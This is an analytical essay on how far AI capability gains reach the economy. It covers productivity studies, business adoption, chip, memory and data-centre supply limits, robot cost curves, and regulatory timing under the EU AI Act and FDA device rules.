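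That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says newer data suggest that AI now speeds developers up materially, and that the real gain is probably larger than the data show. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 10% on the rest. If the developer keeps the first half out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%.

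Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of productivity. A developer might take 45 minutes per task when working on one at a time, and 60 minutes per task when supervising three agents on three tasks. The developer would then finish three tasks an hour instead of one and a third, even though each takes longer.

Studies of output avoid this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reverted did not rise, which is good evidence that the extra changes were not mostly careless. But developers under orders to produce more could have split one large change into two small ones, which also doubles the count. A constant share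 also means twice as many reverted changes, and people had to review all of them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Weak links could account for most of the difference. If coding was about 36% of the original work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before would raise releases by 30%. That share is close to Narayanan's estimate that writing and debugging code make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's job. The match may be a coincidence, since the 2.8 figure assumes a 180% increase, the top of the range, and some of the extra activity may be code that nobody meant to release. The missing downloads need another explanation, which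 may be that users have limited time and don't want 30% more software, even if it is good.

### Firms that use AI

Official surveys show that AI is spreading through businesses but that most still don't use it. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among large firms and 17% among small ones.

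The measured share of US businesses using AI depended heavily on how the Census Bureau worded its survey question. The Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and in the autumn of 2025 about one in ten said yes. When it began asking about AI use in any business function, the share rose to more than one in six. Many of the additional firms presumably use AI for marketing or office work, for example, but make their products as before.

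A private survey, S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026), similarly reports that businesses in every region and sector it tracks are using more AI and plan to invest more in it.

None of these figures measures how deeply a firm has changed. A company counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or the company has rebuilt its customer service around agents. By that test, a factory owner who swapped the steam engine for an electric motor and changed nothing else was a user of electricity. If a fifth of firms use AI and it saves them 5% of the time on a tenth of their work, the whole economy saves only 0.1% of its working time.

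Better measures would count changed procedures, jobs and products. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 signs that AI is transforming the economy, and as of May 2026 seven showed no evidence of it. The lab also found that employment trends in an occupation are related to how much people there use AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they use it to assist their own work. So how firms use AI may matter more than how many use it. The seven negative results fit a slow transformation, but they would also fit the early stage of a fast one, when investment in new ways of working does not yet show up in the data (the J-curve).

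### What each side can claim

People who expect rapid change can fairly say that unreliability at one date is weak evidence of unreliability two years later. If failure is equally likely in each minute of a task, the tasks a model completes 99% of the time are 1/69 as long as those it completes half the time. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, these lengths, or horizons, grow 69-fold in about 22 months. The best models would then complete a task 99% of the time less than two years after completing it half the time, and 99.9% of the time in just under three years. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, since its 50% and 80% horizons have. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which requires more than programming skill, have also risen fast.

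This argument is weakest at the step from 80% to 99% and beyond, which nobody has measured well. Failures that come from long chains of small risks should become less common as models improve, but those caused by a missing skill may persist until developers find and fix that gap. If Todd is right that AI will soon catch up on hard-to-check tasks, many of these gaps would close, but an employer would still need to know when they had.

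The consistency results and the gap between coding and releases support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Better models did not automatically become dependable, and much faster coding produced only a moderate rise in finished software. But the freelance results are evidence against the idea that agents fail at whole jobs for reasons that better models cannot fix. Unreliable AI can also still be used where a person reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a developer could catch them.

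Evaluators could narrow the disagreement by giving each new generation of models the same realistic jobs, running every job many times, and reporting how often all the runs succeed and how much damage the worst failure would have done. They would also need to record how long people took to review the results. If review time per job fell along with the failure rate, companies could give models far more work without adding staff. If only the failure rate fell, the remaining errors would be harder to spot, and a reviewer who had seen 200 correct answers in a row might well miss the next wrong one.

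## Whether production keeps pace with ability

A company that trusts an AI agent with one job may soon want to run a thousand copies of it. The developer can release a better model overnight, but every copy needs chips, memory and electricity for as long as it runs. Once the servers are full, customers have to wait for someone to build more.

### What has to be built

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model and feed it to the die. Advanced packaging joins the parts. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging capacity can limit chip production, so a manufacturer that doubles its output of logic dies can't make more chips if the packaging lines are already full. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, held back AI chip production in 2025.

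New factories take years. The chip maker TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Data centres are quicker to build, but still slow compared with software. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building for AI opened in June 2025. Another was structurally complete by February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but opened only in May 2026. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives a faster figure for China of 100 megawatts in 12 months.

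| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Filling a finished building with AI servers | 3 months |
| Getting a chip from sale into use | 4 months |
| 100 megawatts of data centre in China | 12 months |
| One building at Huawei's Wuhu campus | 18 months |
| One building at Horinger, from starting the shell to near-full operation | 2 years |
| TSMC's first Arizona factory, from announcement to volume production | 4½ years |

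The times for servers, chips and Huawei's buildings are Epoch AI's estimates or working assumptions. Some steps can overlap, since a company can order chips during construction. Even so, one Horinger building takes two years, and at its recent pace the frontier on Epoch AI's index would rise by 28 points in that time. That is more than three-quarters of the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. Data centre planners therefore have to guess what models will need when the building opens.

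Capacity also grows in large steps. Computing power at Horinger went from 19,000 H100-equivalents to 41,000 and then 81,000 as buildings opened. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.) The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, but in February 2025 it went from 100,000 to 200,000 at once. A shortage can therefore last for months and then ease suddenly.

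Each new building also needs power. Horinger's servers draw an estimated 170 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 140,000 American homes. A load of that size requires lines and transformers, and sometimes a new power station.

The memory shortage also affects people who never use AI. Phones and computers need memory from the same few manufacturers, who can earn more by making HBM, so AI demand pushes up the price of ordinary memory too. The cost of making cheap devices rises most in percentage terms. Suppose a budget phone costs $150 to make, including $30 of memory, and an expensive one costs $600, including $60 of memory. If the price of memory doubles, the budget phone costs 20% more to make and the expensive one 10% more.

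### Growth in computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its doubling time has risen from less than five months to nine. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

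Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, while growth in ability sped up from late 2024. More chips may still have contributed to the faster progress, because most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, and the leading developers can buy a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

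A developer's computing power can't grow faster than the world's total indefinitely. Suppose a developer has 10% of the world's AI computing power and expands fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.5-fold. Its share rises by a factor of 1.6 each year, to 16%, 26%, 41% and 66%, and in the fifth year it would need more than the world's total. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total. Investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

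Production can also respond quickly once the factories exist. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, a type of AI chip, than in the second. The mix also shifted to more powerful chips, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

Better chips matter even more for running agents, which depends heavily on fast memory and fast links between chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power alone rose 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

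### Plenty of power and few chips at Horinger

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how many chips the Horinger campus holds. They counted the rooftop cooling units to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and therefore how much power the servers could use. They assumed that each working building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened. They estimated that the campus holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest data centres in China, but this estimate is only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

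The difference comes from chips rather than electricity. China has abundant energy, and Yew and Wen (2026) describe in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* how its boom in power generation could help it narrow the gap. But Huawei has too few chips, and they are weaker than Nvidia's. Its Ascend 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each do about 2.5 times, so Huawei needs more than three chips to match one of either. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

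National totals show a similar imbalance. Everlyn and colleagues put data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1. But according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the United States has ended up with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China with about 10%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The comparison is rough, because many data centres do no AI work and published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

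American export controls are a large part of the reason Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With more memory, Huawei would still be limited by how little computing power its chips deliver per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, which would give it about as much as Nvidia, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power.

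### Better software in place of more hardware

Developers can get more from the chips they already have. Ho and colleagues estimated how much by relating a model's ability to the computing power used to train it:

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is ability, F the number of training operations, k how much ability each increase in computing power adds, and b the quality of the algorithms. They found k by comparing models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained by a single recipe. The average was 0.168. For frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To reach the same ability a year later, a developer could therefore let ln(F) fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, which means about a sixth as many operations.

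The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Two of the families imply gains of four- and fivefold a year, the third implies twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* summarises research that found the computing power needed for a given performance in language models halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.7-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies that better algorithms alone would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so a little over half of its progress would have continued with no extra computing power for training.

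In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of its models' loss after initial training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The figures support a large role for algorithms, and Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in ability, as 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

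backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the count includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get under the figure by leaving out the later stages of training. However, a reply by Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Many data centres could supply that much computing power. Horinger's chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If training used 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed, and ran at 40% of that halved speed, the whole site would need about 36 days to perform 10^26 operations for a single model. A site with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity could therefore train a model on the scale of most of 2026's Claude models in that time, provided its owner knew Anthropic's methods.

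Finding those methods takes much more computing power than using them once. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which is text that models produce to train other models. His figures for single training runs leave out the failed experiments from which Anthropic learned how to make those runs efficient. Better software has considerably reduced the hardware needed for the final run, but it has reduced the hardware needed for the research as a whole by less.

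Efficiency also lowers the cost of using a model. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Those figures include cheaper hardware and changes in what companies charge, so they overstate the gain from software alone. Developers can also use more computing power in training so that the model needs less each time it runs, for example by training a small model on a larger one's answers. Using ten to a hundred times more computing power in training cuts the amount needed for each run roughly tenfold. The extra training is worthwhile for a model that millions of people use, but not for one that answers a few hundred questions.

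### How longer tasks use up the gains

Gains in hardware and efficiency multiply each other. Suppose a company's servers can complete 1,000 one-hour agent tasks a day. Over the next year the hardware improves 4.6-fold, as the world's capacity to run agents recently did, and better software cuts the computing power needed per token to a third. Together these gains raise capacity 13.8-fold, to 13,800 tasks a day.

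But METR's time horizons also grow about tenfold a year, so customers may begin to give agents ten-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks. If token use rises in proportion, each task needs ten times as many tokens. Suppose each token also takes twice as much compute to produce, because the agent has more earlier text to process.

| Change | Tasks completed a day |
|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 |
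| Hardware improves 4.6-fold | 4,600 |
| Software also becomes three times as efficient | 13,800 |
| Tasks become ten times as long | 1,380 |
| Each token also costs twice as much | 690 |

More ambitious use has outweighed the gain in how many tasks the servers can complete, so the company completes fewer than before. If twice as many customers want agents, most of them have to wait. The servers still do almost seven times as much useful work, since 690 ten-hour tasks a day replace 6,900 hours of human labour, up from 1,000.

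Doubling the cost of a token is a cautious assumption. To produce each new token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about all the text so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the sizes of both for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, but many users can share one reading of them. The stored data belongs to a single user and takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for a request of 8,000 tokens, or by the same arithmetic about 4 gigabytes for one of 128,000. SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move some of the data to slower memory.

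Epoch AI estimated that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens and 500 million for requests of 128,000. The longest requests therefore cut output 40-fold. Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year, so a 40-fold increase would take about three years.

Long tasks also need many requests. One hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could finish it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, which is about what 3,300 ordinary requests would use if each had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

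The available evidence suggests that demand is growing faster than supply. The number of tokens Google processed grew about tenfold in a year, and the total for all providers grew by about as much, according to one estimate. Among OpenAI's researchers, the value of coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. That rate cannot last, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows how many of the extra tokens come from small, cheap models. If most of them do, the strain on hardware is much smaller than the totals suggest.

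Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Anthropic has already reduced how much customers may use at busy hours. But small models improve quickly, and future ones may do what only the best models can do now. Production may therefore keep up with last year's abilities while falling behind the newest ones. That would matter less to someone drafting letters than to a laboratory that wants ten thousand of the best AI researchers.

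### Robots and Wright's law

A data centre can serve a million customers in a day, but a robot can work in only one place at a time. Trials of robots controlled by language models test ability, but wide use also requires factories to make motors, gears, batteries and hands for every robot. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, launched its small G1 humanoid in 2024 at a starting price of $16,000. A low price doesn't show that a robot is strong or skilful enough for factory work, or that its maker could supply a million of them.

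Manufacturers usually get cheaper with practice. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Wright's law extends this pattern to the cost of other products:

cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d

where r is the share by which the cost falls at each doubling, and d is the number of times cumulative output has doubled. Suppose manufacturers have built 10,000 humanoid robots of some type, and the latest cost $50,000.

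| Robots built in total | Cost if r is 10% | Cost if r is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 20,000 | $45,000 | $40,000 |
| 80,000 | $36,450 | $25,600 |
| 1.28 million | $23,900 | $10,500 |
| 10.24 million | $17,400 | $5,400 |

The learning rate matters a great deal after ten doublings, and nobody can know it in advance for a new kind of machine. Each doubling also takes twice as many robots as the last. At the higher rate, the first doubling takes 10,000 more robots and lowers the cost of each from $50,000 to $40,000. The last doubling in the table takes more than 5 million more robots and saves about $1,300 on each.

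Wright's law ties cost to cumulative output, so it doesn't predict when costs will fall. If manufacturers build another 10,000 robots next year and double their production every year after that, the total reaches 10.24 million in ten years. If they triple it every year, they pass that total in seven. In either case, suppliers of motors and gears must expand just as fast, and worn-out robots need replacing.

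AI could speed up production, but less than it speeds up programming. If assembly labour makes up 20% of a robot's cost, robots that assembled other robots at no cost would save 20%, as much as one doubling of cumulative production saves at a 20% learning rate. Larger savings would require cheaper parts or a better design, and the factory would need new tools for either.

Better software can also make each robot more useful, which reduces the number needed. A $50,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $5 an hour, before electricity and repairs. If it becomes dependable enough to work three shifts and still lasts five years, the cost falls to $1.67 an hour. At these hourly costs, the purchase price would rarely be the main obstacle, but limited supply could still delay wide use for years. Driverless cars have an advantage in supply because most of each vehicle is an ordinary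 car, which factories already build by the million.

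## Whether regulation keeps pace with ability

A manufacturer that has already built capable robots can't sell them where the law forbids it. The law also tends to change in steps, even when the technology improves smoothly. A bill has no force until legislators pass it. Experts then draft standards, which tell companies in detail how to build and test a product to meet the law's general demands, and governments appoint inspectors. The law's duties take effect on set dates, often all on the same day.

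A law is partly out of date when it takes effect. If legislators need three years from the first draft to the day a law applies, and replace it every five years, the facts behind it are three years old at the start and eight years old by the end. On this schedule, a law that took effect in December 2026 would have been drafted in December 2023, before the first reasoning models.

### Unknown harms and entrenched technology

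In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge wrote that people can easily change a technology in its early years, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the harms are obvious, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that people with a stake in a technology gather around it and obstruct control.

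Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point to other remedies of his that later writers neglect, such as keeping several technologies available. Croy objects that keeping decisions easy to correct costs money, and that someone who can't predict any harm can't tell how much to spend on it. He also thinks complete ignorance is rare. The designers of an electric car in 1990 could foresee far more of its effects than anyone could for the car in 1908.

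How easily a developer can correct an AI model depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, but no company can recall copies that people have downloaded. Gradual progress also helps, because it lets regulators observe harms in weak systems before anyone depends on strong ones. A jump in ability followed by quick adoption would leave them much less time to do so.

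The law professor Gary Marchant describes a related difficulty, the "pacing problem", which concerns speed more than knowledge. He writes in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technologies develop ever faster while legislatures are often gridlocked and agencies rarely update their rules. Some products then fall under obsolete rules and others under none. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he adds that regulators traditionally look at whether a product is safe and works, while new technologies also raise questions about privacy and autonomy. Even a faster agency could not address those questions if it had no legal power over them.

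Marchant's preferred remedy is soft law, which means codes, guidelines and other commitments that governments can't directly enforce. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, calls it the second-best option, necessary because technology is complex, society is divided and regulations are nearly permanent once adopted. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, adapts Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. One weakness is that a company able to tighten a voluntary code in a week can weaken it just as fast.

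Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Larry Downes, who held that technology changes exponentially and law only incrementally. "Incrementally" doesn't describe AI law very well. In July 2026 the European Union delayed one part of its AI law by 16 months, and in the same vote added a ban that took effect within five months.

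### One delay and one addition in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The most extensive duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable.

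| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on nudification apps | Not in the Act | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

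The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay, in its opening paragraphs, to lateness in the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for checking that products comply. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, for example, but the maker of a recruitment tool needs a standard to know which errors to measure and how. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one it has to guess, and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that experts were still drafting the standards when the Omnibus passed.

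Parliament and the member states agreed on the postponement on 7 May 2026, about five months after the Commission proposed it (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July, only six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Until then, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably be postponed.

The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties could have started earlier if the standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible start. Members of the European Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fixed dates don't guarantee that the standards will exist by then.

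At its recent pace, the frontier on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 19 points during the 16-month delay, which is nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That progress won't make the high-risk duties obsolete, because they depend mainly on what a company uses AI for. An employer that sorts job applications with AI should keep records and check for bias whichever model it uses. But if the standards specify tests designed for 2026 models, those tests could be far too easy by 2028.

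The delay will also affect products for longer than 16 months. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This spares companies from redoing old products, but gives them a reason to put off improvements.

The ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude images, passed much faster. Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Members of the European Parliament proposed a ban in March and attached it to the Omnibus, which was already under negotiation. The official reason for adding it was that such tools had spread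 since the original Act. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Lawmakers could move quickly partly because forbidding a recognisable harm takes less preparation than setting up a certification system for thousands of different products. They still had to decide how to treat general image generators, which can produce nude images although nobody built them for that purpose. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended for such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the provider has no adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the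 state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The required protection can therefore rise as the technology improves, without another vote. However, providers face some uncertainty because there is no fixed list of measures to follow.

### Permission without wide use in medical imaging

The latest of the EU's deadlines, August 2028, applies to AI in medical devices, among other products, National Law Review reports. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised such devices since 1995. It authorised ten in the first ten years and 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The FDA's public list had 1,247 entries in July 2025 and 1,614 after the September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About 76% are for radiology,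 where doctors interpret X-rays and other scans.

The count is only a rough measure of what a hospital can buy. The FDA cautions that its list is not comprehensive, and a new version of an old product can have its own entry. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that many specialties that provide a large share of American medical care have few devices.

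Use of medical AI devices has grown much more slowly than the FDA's list of authorised ones. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for procedures that involved AI. Only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease, with about 67,000, and detecting diabetic eye disease, with about 15,000. About 38 million Americans have diabetes. Insurance claims miss every tool without its own billing code, so the real use was higher. In a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology, about 30% of radiologists used AI. Use has probably risen since then, but the FDA had already authorised hundreds of devices by 2023.

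Payment explains part of the gap. A hospital usually receives the same fee for a scan whether or not AI helped read it. Suppose a radiologist costs $4 a minute and a tool costs $2 per scan. The tool saves the hospital money if it saves the radiologist more than 30 seconds per scan. If the radiologist instead spends an extra minute checking the tool's marks, the hospital loses $6 per scan, even if the tool sometimes finds a disease the radiologist would have missed.

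An older technology spread quickly once regulators had approved it and insurers paid for it, but it brought no visible benefit to patients. The FDA approved the first computer program for finding suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and by 2002 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid extra for its use. By 2008, radiologists used such programs on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared screening with and without them in more than 320,000 women. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the programs and 87.3% without.

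About 96% of the AI medical devices on the FDA's 2025 list went through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That is often enough to establish that a device is reasonably safe and does what its maker claims, but clearance rarely requires a trial of whether patients live longer.

Liability also limits how much work a tool can save. Makers sell most imaging AI as an aid to a doctor, who remains responsible for the diagnosis and so still has to look at the scan. If the doctor overrules a correct warning, the record of that warning may become evidence in a lawsuit. By contrast, the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, in 2018 to give a result without a specialist's review. Its maker also accepts liability for errors when clinics use it as directed. The system can therefore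 replace a step in the process, but it had no billing code of its own until 2021.

The remaining difficulty is fitting a tool into the working day. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous condition, and a tool detects nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. Staff would get about 50 false alarms along with the nine correct ones, and many tools look for only one condition. AI has spread faster where hospitals had less to install. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic patient records, according to US government figures, and most of them got it from the company that supplied their records system. Convenience can also spread a poor product, as it did with Epic's sepsis software.

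### Delayed benefits and neglected dangers

A rule that holds back a safe and useful product does harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody can name the patients whom a missing device would have saved. Suppose a type of diagnostic tool saves 500 lives a year, but one tool in ten has a hidden fault that would kill 5,000 people before anyone noticed. A two-year review that catches every fault prevents an average of 500 deaths per tool, but delaying the nine good tools leads to an average of 900. A one-year review that catches the same faults still prevents 500 deaths, and the delay leads to only 450. The case against slow regulation is therefore strongest where regulators could reach the same verdict sooner. People who think rules have delayed driverless cars reason in the same way.

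The FDA has authorised more than a thousand AI imaging devices, but hospitals use few of them widely, which weakens the claim that permission is usually the main obstacle. However, the FDA's list leaves out devices that nobody built because approval would have cost too much, and it consists mostly of tools with a narrow purpose. A general-purpose model that can discuss any scan fits badly into a process that authorises each device for a stated use. The FDA has published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of devices with generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Until the FDA settles these questions, a company with a good generative AI device can't be sure what it has to prove.

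Some delays have a fairly simple remedy. Since 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device ask the FDA to approve planned changes in advance. The maker describes how it will update the AI and which tests each new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release versions within those limits without a new application. This comes close to Collingridge's advice, because it makes a device easier to correct.

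People who worry more about dangers can cite the same nudification ban as an example of slow regulation. In 2019 an app called DeepNude could already turn photographs of women into fake nudes, so the EU's ban came seven years after the technology, though less than a year after the scandal. Rules often follow visible harm. That is tolerable if the first harms are small enough to learn from, but much less so if the first serious case could be a pandemic or a successful attack on a power grid.

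AI's capabilities grow faster than the evidence about its risks, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but AI can change again before the evidence about the previous version is complete.

Uneven progress makes regulation harder to time. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that a plateau would make politicians complacent and discredit people who had warned of rapid change, while chips kept getting cheaper. A new method could then use the extra computing power all at once. Companies would already have AI built into their products, so a new model would spread faster than the first chatbots did. No long plateau followed his essay, and progress sped up within months,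 so his fear about how governments would react has not been tested.

The two complaints are compatible. In a single law, the EU banned apps that had been around for years and postponed duties because they had become too burdensome. A government can be too slow to approve one product and too slow to forbid another, often because it has too few people who understand the technology.

### Rules triggered by measured ability

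A rule can also take effect when AI reaches a certain ability, as Woods proposes. Legislators or companies agree on the duty in advance, so they don't need a new vote when AI reaches that ability. The AI Act contains a rough version of this, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties, and the Commission's AI Office began to enforce the Act in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

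A great advantage of using computing power as a regulatory trigger is that developers have to plan for it months ahead, so no model can cross the threshold by surprise. But computing power is a poor measure of ability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls each year to a sixth of its previous level. At that rate, two years after legislators set a threshold of 10^25 operations, a model trained with about 3 × 10^23 could match one that had only just reached the threshold when it was set.

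California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A definition written to cover the most capable models can thus miss some of them within about a year. The European rule is less prone to this problem because its threshold is lower and the Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities.

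Under their own policies, AI companies aim to measure dangerous abilities directly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they will manage risks as their models improve. Under a typical policy, a company must have certain protections in place before it releases a model that tests show could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

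Anthropic's first policy of this kind, from 2023, required tests at least every three months during training, and again whenever effective computing power, which also counts gains from better algorithms, had grown fourfold. The company set its warning threshold below the level of ability it considered dangerous. Whether such a margin is wide enough depends on how unevenly ability grows.

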